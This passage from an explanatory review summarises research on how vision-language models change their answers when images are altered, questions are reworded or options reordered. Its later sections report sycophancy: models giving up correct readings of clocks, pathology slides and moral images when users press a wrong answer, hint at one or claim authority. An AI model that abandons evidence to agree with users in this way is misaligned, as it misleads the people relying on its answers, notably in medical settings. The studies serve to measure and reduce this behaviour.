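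If those flips had been spread randomly across images, eight shifts would have affected almost half of the images, since $1 - 0.92^8 \approx 0.49$. The actual figure was 19 per cent, so the flips were concentrated in a minority of images. Counting and reading text were among the less stable tasks. On another set of questions, at least one shift changed the answer for 31 per cent of images in each of those categories, compared with 15 per cent for visual reasoning.

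Rounding on the server changes an answer only when two tokens are almost tied, but a small change to the picture can move the probabilities much further. When Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted one photo by two pixels, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, went from yes to no when asked whether there were two monarch butterflies. They attribute this to large swings in probability, not to small movements around 50 per cent. This may be because even a tiny shift moves every patch boundary relative to the picture, which changes the contents of all the patches.

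The team switched sampling off, but reported flip rates for GPT-4o and Gemini without a baseline from repeated runs on unaltered images. Some of the 6 to 8 per cent flip rate may therefore be due to the servers rather than to changes in the images.

*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) reports tests at several JPEG quality levels that people can hardly tell apart, and concludes that compression alone can change the ranking of models with similar scores. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) gives an example with a slight change in exposure. The two answers were identical until one had "a new task" where the other had "another task", and they ended with different predictions. Accuracy scores can miss such flips because some correct wrong answers, which can offset new errors.

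*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that a newer open model, Qwen3-VL-2B, also changed its answer for about 38 per cent of images under at least one alteration, although the alterations included rotation and text written over the picture. All the models named here are either small or about two years old, so current flagship models may be more consistent.

### A new photo of the same meal

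In *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, Wang, Lane and Waki (2026) of the University of Tokyo measured how much a new photo of the same meal adds to the variation between runs. They collected 20 pairs of photos, each pair showing the same meal. Ten pairs differed in camera angle and ten in the arrangement of the dishes. They sent each photo to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 in 60 separate requests per model, with a fixed prompt and settings meant to remove randomness. They asked for the meal's energy, carbohydrate, protein, fat, fibre and salt each time.

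Let $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ be one estimate from each photo in a pair, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ the averages that the model would reach over many runs. The difference $D = Y_A - Y_B$ then consists of the gap between the two averages plus the random deviations of the two runs. Because the requests are independent, the cross terms average out to zero when $D$ is squared, which leaves

$$E[D^2] = (\mu_A - \mu_B)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y_A) + \mathrm{Var}(Y_B)$$

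The term $(\mu_A - \mu_B)^2$ is the variation between images, and the sum of the two variances is the variation within images. Suppose the carbohydrate estimates average 60 g for photo A, with a standard deviation of 3 g, and 72 g for photo B, with a standard deviation of 4 g. The variation between images is $12^2 = 144$ and the variation within images is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. The total is 169, so an estimate from photo A and an estimate from photo B will typically differ by $\sqrt{169} = 13$ g.

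In this example, averaging five runs per photo would cut the variation within images from 25 to 5, but the typical difference would fall only from 13 g to 12.2 g, because repeating the request does little to reduce differences that come from the photo. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest combining several photos of a meal as well as several requests, though they note that this adds effort, delay and cost.

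GPT-5.1, the newer model, varied more overall than GPT-4o, mainly because its estimates differed more between photos of the same meal. When given the same photo repeatedly, the two models varied by similar amounts. GPT-4o's estimates changed more when the dishes were rearranged than when the camera angle changed, while GPT-5.1's changed about equally in both cases. For both models, energy estimates varied least relative to their size. Estimates of salt and fibre, which leave few visible clues in a photo, varied far more.

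The team think that GPT-5.1 may be more sensitive to small visual details. Resizing is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI lists the same tile rules for both models. Sensitivity is not always a fault, since a good model should raise its estimate if a new angle reveals rice under the curry. The study can't show whether GPT-5.1's changes were of this kind, because the team measured only precision and did not compare the estimates with the meals' true contents. Twenty pairs is also a small sample. Two of the three authors hold equity in WaShiLa Health, a start-up that hopes to commercialise the technology, although a finding that the estimates are unstable is unlikely to help promote it.

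### Are changes to the image worse than changes to the wording?

Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, put both kinds of change on one scale. They gave 22 open models multiple-choice questions from seven datasets and altered either the picture or the question in 11 ways. Because the number of options varied, and with it the chance of a lucky match, the team rescaled the share of matching answers, $s$, by the share expected from chance:

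$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \frac{s - s_{\text{random}}}{1 - s_{\text{random}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the answers always match, and 0 means that they match no more often than guesses would. On a question with two options, a score of 0.63 corresponds to matching answers about 82 per cent of the time. Six of the alterations should have left the answer unchanged:

| Change to the wording | Consistency | Change to the image | Consistency |
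|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction instead of a question | 0.78 | Blur | 0.79 |
| Shorter question | 0.73 | Rotation by 90 degrees | 0.67 |
| Longer question | 0.63 | Brighter lighting | 0.63 |

On these averages, changes to the image affected the answers about as much as changes to the wording. But the comparison depends on how strong each change was, and there is no natural scale for comparing brighter lighting with a longer question. Even among image changes, rotating a picture by 90 degrees alters it far more than re-saving it.

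The models did worse on the other five alterations, which should have changed the answer. In one, the team showed two pictures, asked which had more of some quality, and then replaced that picture with one that should have less of it than the other. The models' consistency score was 0.00, so they changed their answer no more reliably than if they had guessed. A model that keeps its answer when the picture changes may have failed to detect the change.

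All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the team chose open models because they needed access to the answer probabilities. The newer test by Rosenfeld and colleagues gave a similar result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, released in 2025. More than 60 per cent of its answers stayed the same across every change to the image, and more than 60 per cent stayed the same across every rephrasing of the question, but only about half did so across both.

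## How much does the wording of the question matter?

Schmalfuss and colleagues found that changes to the wording and changes to the picture had effects of similar size. But there are several kinds of wording change, and only some of them should leave the answer the same. Suppose someone uploads a photo of a beagle asleep on a doorstep and asks, "What breed is the dog in this picture?" The table shows six ways to change that question.

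| Kind of change | Example | Should the answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Which breed of dog does this picture show?" | Yes |
| Added instruction | "What breed is the dog in this picture? Be concise." | The breed should, the length should not |
| Answer format | "Answer with one letter: (A) beagle, (B) foxhound, (C) basset hound." | Yes, if the options include the right breed |
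| Order of options | "(A) basset hound, (B) beagle, (C) foxhound" | The breed should, the letter should not |
| Language | "¿De qué raza es el perro de esta foto?" | Yes, if the translation is exact |
| Presupposition | "Is there a dog in this picture?" | No, but the two answers must be compatible |

The conditions in the last column are easy to overlook. Asking for a short answer can remove useful doubt, turning "probably a beagle, though it could be a young foxhound" into "Beagle". Translating a question can change what a category includes. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, so a translator has to pick one for "blue cars", and the correct count may depend on that choice.

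A user who asks "What breed is the dog?" assumes that the photo shows a dog. If the animal is a fox, no breed is correct, and a good answer points out the mistake. A chatbot that names a breed but answers "No" to "Is there a dog?" contradicts itself, and a tester can detect this without knowing what the photo shows. A remark such as "it looks like a beagle to me" is different because it reveals the user's opinion. The next section covers such remarks.

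### Asking the same thing in other words

In *MM-R3*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of paraphrase separately from the effect of repetition. They took questions of more than ten words about photos and infographics, had GPT-3.5 write three rephrasings of each, and gave them to nine models. To measure repetition, they sent the same request four times. Software scored each pair of answers for similarity in meaning, with 1 meaning identical, and the team counted pairs that scored above 0.7 as consistent. The table shows results for five of the models.

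| Model | Accuracy on rephrased questions | Consistency, identical questions | Consistency, rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 50.2% | 76.1% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 85.4% | 60.9% |
| Gemini | 39.4% | 86.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 36.3% | 93.3% | 55.3% |
| LLaVA 1.5M | 31.0% | 100% | 48.5% |

GPT-4V was more accurate than GPT-4o but less consistent. Qwen-VL-Chat was as consistent as GPT-4V, but its accuracy was 14 points lower. LLaVA, run at temperature zero, always gave the same answer when the same question was repeated, yet more than half of its answer pairs did not match when the wording changed. Testing only for repeatability would not have revealed this sensitivity to wording.

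Some of the drop comes from the rephrasings themselves. People judged 93 per cent of a sample of them equivalent to the original question. If the faulty ones are spread at random, about 13.5 per cent ($1 - 0.93^2$) of the pairs contain at least one. These pairs could account for at most about half of GPT-4o's fall of 24.5 points. One original question asks about organisations that "do not plan to use social media" to screen employees, while a rephrasing also includes organisations that do not currently use it. Another asks, "Can you identify the material from which the vessels in the picture were made?" Several models that had answered "copper" to the other versions replied "yes", which answers the question literally but is useless to the user.

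Consistency can also improve without any gain in accuracy. The team trained a small add-on for BLIP-2, an older open model, to make its output depend less on surface wording. BLIP-2's consistency on rephrased questions rose from 48.2 to 58.0 per cent, while the share of its answers that matched the reference fell from 25.1 to 24.1 per cent.

### The order of the options

A model choosing from a list of answers may favour a particular position in the list. In *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts*, Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) showed models a picture with three captions, two true and one false, and asked them to pick the false one. They repeated every question with the false caption in first, second and third place.

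The accuracy of BakLLaVA, a small open model, depended heavily on the position of the false caption. With one wording, on a set of 245 examples, the model found the false caption 37 per cent of the time when that caption came first, 31 per cent when it came second and 87 per cent when it came last. A model that always answered "(3)" would score 0, 0 and 100 per cent. BakLLaVA's 87 per cent therefore partly reflects a preference for the last option, and its average of 52 per cent is a fairer estimate of its ability.

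Rewording the question also had a large effect on BakLLaVA. On another set of 1,652 examples, with the false caption last, it scored 83 per cent when asked "Which one of the three captions does not match the image?" and 42 per cent when asked "Which of the three captions does not correspond to the image?"

GPT-4o was steadier, but the order of the captions still changed its accuracy by up to 12.5 points. Taking the majority answer across the three orders did not reliably improve accuracy. On the 245 examples, GPT-4o scored between 65 and 71 per cent in the individual orders but only 62 per cent by majority vote. The vote could score this low only if GPT-4o found the false caption in exactly one order for at least 16 per cent of the examples.

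The GPT-4o test also shows that a presupposition in the question can raise accuracy. Two of the wordings asked whether any caption failed to match and allowed the answer "none". A third required a choice among the three captions, which presupposes that one of them is false. On the same 245 examples, GPT-4o averaged 49 per cent when it could answer "none" and 68 per cent when it could not. Guessing is easier with three options than with four, but that accounts for at most 8 points of the difference. The presupposition helped because one caption was in fact false. If all three had been true, GPT-4o could not have answered the third wording correctly.

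### The format of the answer

*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) reports the widest of these tests, with 61 prompts in 15 categories. The prompts vary features that include option labels, spelling, length, step-by-step reasoning, hints, personas, answer format, threats of penalties and offers of a $100 tip. They were tested with ten models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMStar (1,500 questions about images), MMMU-Pro (1,730 questions from 30 academic subjects) and MVBench (questions about video). Eight of the models were open, meaning anyone can download their weights. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were proprietary and available only as a service.

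The table gives accuracy on MMStar for four of the models. The pictures, questions and answer options are the same in every row, and only the closing instruction differs.

| Closing instruction | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | InternVL2.5-38B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly" | 53.5% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 61.5% |
| The same with most words misspelt ("Ansr with the optin lttr…") | 52.1% | 51.5% | 68.1% | 61.7% |
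| Respond only with the letter | 51.0% | 53.1% | 68.0% | 60.9% |
| Answer in the form "Answer: B" | 57.8% | 52.4% | 67.1% | 61.1% |
| Put "Answer: B" on the last line of the response | 62.3% | 63.1% | 67.1% | 59.3% |

The misspellings hardly mattered. Mentioning a last line in the prompt raised both proprietary models' scores by about 10 points compared with asking for a bare letter. On MMMU-Pro, the same change raised GPT-4o's score from 52.7 to 66.2 per cent, a gain close to the 15 per cent that the team reports as the largest effect of a minor change in wording.

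The likely reason is that asking for the answer on the last line prompts the model to write something before it. A model that may reply only with a letter has to choose its answer in the first token. If the letter comes at the end, the model can write out its reasoning first and use that text as input when choosing the letter. GPT-4o did about as well with the last-line instruction as with an explicit request to think step by step (66.2 against 66.5 per cent on MMMU-Pro). "Be concise" may have a weaker, opposite effect. Both proprietary models date from 2024, and the format may affect the reasoning models that have since become standard less, because they generate intermediate text before the visible answer anyway.

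Variation between repeated runs is too small to explain these differences. Over three runs on MMStar, the open models' accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 points. The team set the proprietary models to temperature zero, which doesn't guarantee identical answers, but over 1,500 questions the remaining changes would mostly cancel out.

The choice of instruction can change which model scores higher. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL2.5-38B leads GPT-4o by 59.3 to 53.5 per cent with the first instruction in the table, but GPT-4o leads by 66.2 to 57.7 per cent with the last one.

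### Are open models really steadier?

Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are more sensitive to wording because their training makes them follow instructions more closely. The results from their most extreme prompt support this. They asked each model to act as a careless student who overlooks visual details and makes frequent mistakes. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on MMMU-Pro fell from 58.3 to 18.3 per cent, and GPT-4o's score on MMStar fell from 53.5 to 28.3 per cent. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 43.1 per cent on MMMU-Pro with or without the persona.

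Random guessing among four options would give about 25 per cent. Gemini scored lower, so it probably gave wrong answers to some questions it could have got right, although replies without a usable letter also counted as wrong. Either way, Gemini was following an instruction to make mistakes, so its 40-point drop doesn't show a failure to cope with a paraphrase. LLaVA's score stayed steady because it ignored the instruction.

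However, the comparison between the two groups has a flaw, because the team ended many of the prompts with different instructions for open and proprietary models. In the step-by-step prompt, the team told the open models to think step by step but also to respond only with a letter. This left them nowhere to write the steps, so it is unsurprising that they gained nothing from the prompt. The contrast in the table above is safer evidence because both groups received essentially the same instructions.

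Some open models' scores also varied widely with the wording of the prompt. InternVL2.5-1B, the smallest, scored between 28.7 and 51.3 per cent on MMStar, while the 38-billion-parameter version scored between 59.5 and 69.6 per cent.

### How the question changes what the model takes from the picture

The question is part of the input for every token of the reply, so changing its wording can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, as rounding can. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) showed that the question can also change the vectors that represent the picture.

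The experiments used two open models, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, and mostly simple images of coloured shapes. The question came before the image, so the model already had it when processing the image's vectors. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell, from one object's vectors alone, whether the question was about that object. These models process their input in a series of layers. The classifier did no better than chance in the first layers but became accurate in the middle and later ones, which means that the object's vectors had come to carry information about whether the question concerned it. When the text only described the objects and asked nothing, the classifier stayed at chance in every layer.

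To test whether the mark affects the answer, the team computed the average difference between an object's vectors when the question was about it and when it was not. This let them add the mark to an object or remove it. In one example, the image contained one green shape and the question asked how many there were. After the team added the mark to a blue cross, the model answered "2". Such changes altered the answer to about 60 per cent of counting questions and to nearly all questions about whether a shape was present or which shape was in a given position, such as to the left of a green circle. The marks also worked on ordinary photographs.

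In the model's later layers, the question strengthened particular features. "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" made shape more prominent in the objects' vectors, and replacing "shape" with "color" made colour more prominent. When the team froze the relevant object's vectors so that the question could no longer change them, the model became less confident of the correct answer.

This plausibly explains why "How many cars?" and "How many vehicles?" can lead to different counts for the same car park, since the second question should also mark the delivery van. It less clearly explains the effects of paraphrase, because the prompts that Song and colleagues compared asked for different things, whereas two good paraphrases should mark the same objects. The order of the input also matters. In a model that reads strictly from start to finish, a question placed after the image can't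 change the image's vectors, though it still influences what the model takes from them.

### Two ways to measure the effect

Accuracy figures give little information about how many individual answers changed. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to count the cars in five photos, using five wordings of the question. The column headings give the correct counts.

| Wording | Photo 1 (23) | Photo 2 (12) | Photo 3 (8) | Photo 4 (31) | Photo 5 (17) | Accuracy |
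|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How many cars are in this picture?" | 21 | 12 | 8 | 31 | 16 | 60% |
| "Count the cars in this picture." | 22 | 11 | 8 | 31 | 17 | 60% |
| "What is the number of cars in this picture?" | 23 | 13 | 9 | 31 | 17 | 60% |
| "How many cars does this picture show?" | 23 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 17 | 60% |
| "Tell me how many cars are in this picture." | 23 | 12 | 8 | 29 | 18 | 60% |

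The first measure is the gap between the best and the worst accuracy. Here it is zero, because every wording gets three photos right.

The second is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of wordings that produce the same answer for the same photo. If $n$ wordings produce several distinct answers, and $n_k$ wordings give answer $k$, then

$$A = \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For photo 1, the chatbot answers 23 under three wordings, 21 under one and 22 under one, so $A = (3 \times 2)/(5 \times 4) = 0.3$. $A$ is also 0.3 for each of the other photos, so the agreement is 30 per cent. Another chatbot might answer 21 for photo 1 and 11 for photo 2 under every wording, and be right about the rest. It would also have an accuracy of 60 per cent and a gap of zero, but its agreement would be 100 per cent.

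A change in answers can also widen the accuracy gap while raising agreement. If the chatbot had answered correctly about photos 3 and 4 under the fourth wording, accuracy for that wording would be 100 per cent and the gap would grow from zero to 40 points. Agreement would rise from 30 to 42 per cent, because those two answers would now match the majority.

A gap in accuracy sets a minimum for the number of answers that changed. GPT-4o's 13.5-point gap on MMMU-Pro means that at least about 230 of the 1,730 answers went from wrong to right. The total number of changes is probably higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For the same reason, LLaVA-OneVision's answers may have differed between correct and misspelt instructions even though its scores were nearly identical. Both measures also include ordinary variation between runs, so a tester has to repeat each request to separate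 that variation from the effect of wording.

### Does strict scoring exaggerate the problem?

One objection to these studies is that scoring software may count a change in the form of a reply as a change of answer. For example, a program that looks for a single letter will reject a correct answer written in words. Ismithdeen and colleagues found several cases where the form of the reply was the problem. MiniCPM-V 2.6 lost 12.6 points on MMStar under one prompt, and its replies included the literal placeholder "$LETTER" from the instructions. Molmo-7B lost 20.5 points when the prompt ended with the stray characters "(A/A/A/A)", which it copied. A user would rightly call such replies failures, but they don't show whether the model recognised what was in the picture.

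The objection is much weaker for GPT-4o's gain from the last-line instruction. If the program found no letter, a second model, GPT-4o mini, tried to work out the intended option. The team checked the results by hand on MMStar, and the extracted answers matched a human reading in 99.3 per cent of cases for GPT-4o and 99.7 per cent for InternVL2.5-38B. Errors in less than 1 per cent of cases can't produce a difference of 11 points. A smaller doubt remains because the team left out questions that GPT-4o refused to answer, so the set of scored questions may have varied slightly between prompts.

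The effect also remains when answers are scored by meaning. The consistency figures from Chou and colleagues allow for differences in how answers are phrased, and GPT-4o's consistency still fell from 85.4 to 60.9 per cent. The result does not depend on the 0.7 cut-off, since the average similarity between its answers also fell, from 0.89 to 0.72.

Similarity scores have the opposite weakness, because they give credit for answers that are merely related. In one of the team's examples, "stainless steel" scores 0.51 for similarity to the correct answer, "copper". The problem is likely to be worse for counts, since "There are 21 cars in the picture" and "There are 23 cars in the picture" differ by a single token and could easily pass as equivalent. For the car park, a tester should extract and compare the numbers in the replies.

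## How far does the user's own opinion move the answer?

People who ask about a photo often reveal the answer they expect. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to move its answer towards what the user appears to believe or want, against the evidence. It can lead a model to give different answers about the same photo to two people, or to one person who asks twice but mentions a guess only once.

Suppose someone uploads a photo of a bookcase they have built. It has five shelves, and the second one visibly slopes. The user's opinion can enter the conversation in four ways:

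| Kind of influence | What the user writes | A sycophantic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leading question | "The shelves are all level, aren't they?" | "Yes, they look level." |
| Wrong answer suggested in advance | "How many shelves are there? I think it's six." | "There are six." |
| Pushback after a correct answer | "No, there are six." | "You're right, there are six." |
| Request for praise | "I built this myself! What do you think?" | Praise that leaves out the slope |

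A tester can check the first three answers against the picture. Praise is harder to score, because a kind answer that leaves out the slope isn't false, and some models would have praised the bookcase anyway. In *SycoPhantasy*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had six small open models score how well computer-generated portraits matched written descriptions. No user was hoping for a high score, yet one model averaged 88.8 out of 100 and almost never gave a low score and justified it. A high score from a model like that isn't evidence that it is flattering the user.

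### Why would a model agree with a mistake?

The usual explanation is that people reward agreement. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Developers then usually ask people which of two answers is better and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones (preference training). If the raters like answers that agree with them, this last stage will make the model more agreeable.

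The first half of this account is well supported. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people, and the automated raters trained on their choices, often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Researchers had rarely tested the second half, that preference training makes the finished model sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Their three text-only tests measured how often a model gave up correct answers when challenged, echoed the user's opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice.

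In all nine comparisons (three models on three tests), the model had reached at least 92 per cent of its later sycophancy score before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest rise after fine-tuning came in a different stage, which rewarded checkable answers rather than human approval. During that stage, OLMo 3's score for echoing opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent.

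These results are evidence against human ratings being the main cause, at least in small text models. The ratings could still have had an indirect effect if some of the example answers used in fine-tuning came from models that had already been through preference training. Commercial models may also go through much more preference training, and OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 suggests that late changes to a model can matter.

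### A wrong hint next to the picture

In 2024, Li and colleagues published MM-SY, the first benchmark for sycophancy about images. Across its ten tasks, models often gave up correct answers when the user disagreed, whatever the picture showed.

*PENDULUM* (Rahman, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding hints to prompts. In one example, two small open models, Llama 3.2 11B and Janus-Pro 7B, correctly counted three football players in a photo. When the prompt included a hint that there were two, both answered "two".

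The full benchmark has 2,003 questions about 751 images. The team asked five models each question with no hint, with a correct hint and with a wrong hint. The table gives accuracy in each case, followed by two kinds of change as a percentage of all questions. The first is a right answer that became wrong with the wrong hint. The second is an answer that was right with no hint and with the wrong hint, but wrong with the correct hint.

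| Model | No hint | Correct hint | Wrong hint | Wrong hint spoiled a right answer | Only the correct hint spoiled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 81% | 73% | 5% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 82% | 67% | 8% | 3% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 65% | 80% | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 52% | 61% | 46% | 13% | 6% |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 48% | 69% | 28% | 23% | 2% |

The hints affected answers most on the hardest pictures. On visual puzzles, such as working out the number of a parking space hidden under a car, Qwen-VL-Max scored 43 per cent with no hint, 100 per cent with a correct hint and 3 per cent with a wrong one. It must have repeated the hint nearly every time, so its perfect score doesn't measure its ability to solve puzzles.

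GPT-5's result with wrong hints may reflect an error in the published table. Its accuracy is identical with wrong hints and with no hint in all six image categories, although the wrong hints reportedly spoiled 5 per cent of its answers. Gains could exactly offset the losses in one category, but that is unlikely to happen in all six.

Rahman and colleagues compare the cases in the last column to reactance, the human urge to resist being told what to think. A simpler explanation is that answers vary between runs regardless of the hint. That variation could account for much of GPT-5's 5 per cent, but not Janus-Pro's 23 per cent.

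### Five ways to press a wrong answer

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on images. The team used 462 questions from four datasets: 62 photos of clocks, 150 yes-or-no questions about pathology images, 150 mathematics problems with figures, and 100 questions that test for racial stereotypes using photos of people. They prepared a wrong answer for each question. For a clock, this was usually the time someone would read if they mistook the hour hand for the minute hand.

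The study tested five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For each model, it kept only the questions the model had answered correctly without pressure, which left between 214 and 308. It then presented the wrong answer in five ways. In the single-turn setting, the question and the user's claim arrived together in a new conversation. In the multi-turn setting, the user made the claim after the model had answered correctly and asked it to reconsider, with its answer and reasoning still in the context.

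Three language models judged by majority vote whether each final answer had changed to the user's wrong one. Three of the researchers also labelled 200 of the replies by hand, and agreed with the majority verdicts about as well as they agreed with each other. The table gives the answer-level rate, which is the share of final answers that changed to the user's, averaged over the five models tested.

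| Pressure | What the user does | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | States the wrong answer as a fact | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Authority | Claims expertise or rank | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| Social | Says that other people agree | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Belief | Says they believe it | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| Conviction | Says they are confident of it | 24.0% | 23.8% |

A bare statement, such as "The clock shows 4:10", had the largest effect, even though it gives the model no reason to accept the claim. This may be because it reads as a fact given in the question, while "I'm convinced the clock shows 4:10" is marked as someone's opinion.

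The models differed as much as the kinds of pressure did. The next table also gives answer-level rates.

| Model | Statement, single-turn | Mean, single-turn | Statement, multi-turn | Mean, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 66.8% | 59.6% | 58.4% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 78.9% | 43.4% | 68.1% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 40.1% | 60.4% | 51.2% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 52.7% | 36.9% | 31.3% | 10.8% |
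| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 30.8% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 23.6% |

Grok's mean fell by 26 points in the multi-turn setting, while Claude's rose by 11. Claude changed most under conviction, where its rate rose from 14.4 to 42.1 per cent. So whether it is safer to give an opinion before or after the chatbot answers depends on the chatbot.

The results could still have depended on the team's exact wording. To check, they wrote three more versions of each kind of pressure and repeated part of the single-turn test. Results varied about twice as much between kinds of pressure as between wordings of the same kind. Statement still ranked first and authority second. The order of the other three was less certain, because the results for conviction were not clearly different from those for belief or social pressure.

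The results also depend on which questions each model initially answered correctly. On the 126 questions that all five models got right, the five kinds of pressure ranked in the same order, but the rates were up to 20 points lower in the single-turn setting. Questions that every model can answer are probably easier, and a model is less likely to change its answer to an easy question.

### Does the reasoning change too?

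The team also recorded a reasoning-level rate, which counts replies in which the model gives in to the user's claim in its written reasoning, whatever its final answer. The two rates differed by an average of only 1.4 points in the single-turn setting and 0.8 in the multi-turn setting. Models rarely reasoned their way to the right answer and then gave the user's answer.

The reasoning-level rate was highest for the pathology images. In the multi-turn setting it rose from 76.4 to 95.7 per cent for Claude, from 60.5 to 86.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 25.7 to 58.4 per cent for Gemini. When a model's reasoning about a clock changed to match the user's opinion, the change usually began in its description of the picture, where it reported the hands in a different position. The team treat that finding as exploratory because their human labellers often disagreed about where the change began.

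Sycophantic reasoning and a sycophantic answer could occur together without one causing the other, so the team tested what happened when they changed the reasoning. They took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, and replaced the reasoning it had written under pressure with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure. They left the image and the user's claim in place, and the model then had to produce only the final answer. The team could do this with three of the five models.

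Restoring the text made 79.2 per cent of the sycophantic answers to the mathematics problems correct again. Gemini and Grok recovered in almost every case and GPT-5.4 Mini in half. On the pathology images, the same change recovered only 31.4 per cent. A mathematics answer follows from a chain of steps, and the restored text may have led almost directly to it. A yes-or-no judgement about a slide depends less on such a chain, so the user's claim can sway it more easily.

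This may help explain why Grok did so much better in the multi-turn setting, where its own correct reasoning was still in the context. But Gemini also recovered almost every mathematics answer, and its multi-turn rate went up, so this can't be the full explanation.

### Medical and moral images

*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) gives examples of models that changed a correct reading of a medical image because they were told that a superior or a group of colleagues disagreed. One of its prompts contains no suggested answer, only a remark that compression may have damaged the image and a question about what the model would say if it had a better one. A real user could easily make a similar remark, and it might be true.

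Mistakes are harder to define for moral questions. Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, showed 13 models pictures of people's behaviour from two datasets, asked whether the behaviour was morally wrong, and then disagreed with the answer without giving a reason. Open models changed their answers in 33.5 per cent of cases on one dataset and 42.9 per cent on the other. Proprietary models averaged 7.3 and 16.4 per cent, and GPT-4o changed its answers in 2.5 and 8.7 per cent of cases.

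Qwen2-VL-2B had the highest sycophancy rate in the study, 73 per cent. It first called 73 per cent of the pictures "not morally wrong" and the other 27 per cent "morally wrong". After the user disagreed with each answer, it called every picture "morally wrong", even when the user was arguing the opposite. The scoring counted each changed answer as sycophancy, but the rate does not measure deference, because the model was no longer responding to the picture or the user.

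### When is it reasonable to change the answer?

The person who built the bookcase can see it from every side. If they say it has six shelves, a plant may be hiding one in the photo, and a chatbot that ignored their claim would miss useful evidence.

Bayes' rule shows how much a claim should count. Suppose there are either five shelves or six, and let $r$ be the probability that the user reports the number correctly. After the user says "six", the odds are

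$$\frac{P(\text{six} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{five} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{six})}{P(\text{five})} \times \frac{r}{1-r}$$

If the photo is blurred and the model puts 70 per cent on five, hearing "six" from a user who is right 90 per cent of the time should raise the probability of six from 30 to 79 per cent, so the model should change its answer. If the photo is clear and the model puts 99 per cent on five, the same claim raises the probability of six only from 1 to 8 per cent, so the model should keep its answer. A flip rate counts a change in either case as sycophancy.

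Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy is a faulty form of in-context updating, the useful process of revising an answer in light of new information in the conversation. They gave four recent commercial models text-only exam questions, added a claim that supported a wrong answer, and varied its source. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the credible source.

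To test whether the models were trying to please the user, the team also told them either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence that the models weren't simply seeking approval, though training on human ratings could have produced a habit of agreement that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

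Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggested answer in 78 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in only 21 per cent. A test that measured only this would make Opus look far less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Sonnet adopted it 98 per cent of the time and Opus only 27 per cent. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so Opus was better at resisting mistakes partly because it rejected most suggestions, including many correct ones.

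Giving in to users and accepting correct suggestions seem to depend on some of the same weights. Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in two small open models. The models gave in to users less often and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources. The change did not consistently reduce flattery, so a model may use different processes to respond to a request to praise the bookcase and to a claim that it has six shelves.

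In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models, mainly on short written stories about moral choices. A user's mildly worded opinion moved a model's answers about 40 points more on stories where they already varied between runs than on stories where they were always the same. We would expect this of a system that weighs evidence. But Claude Sonnet 5's answers also moved by 17.5 points on stories where its 21 earlier runs had all agreed, which seems too large a shift for a mild opinion given without a reason.

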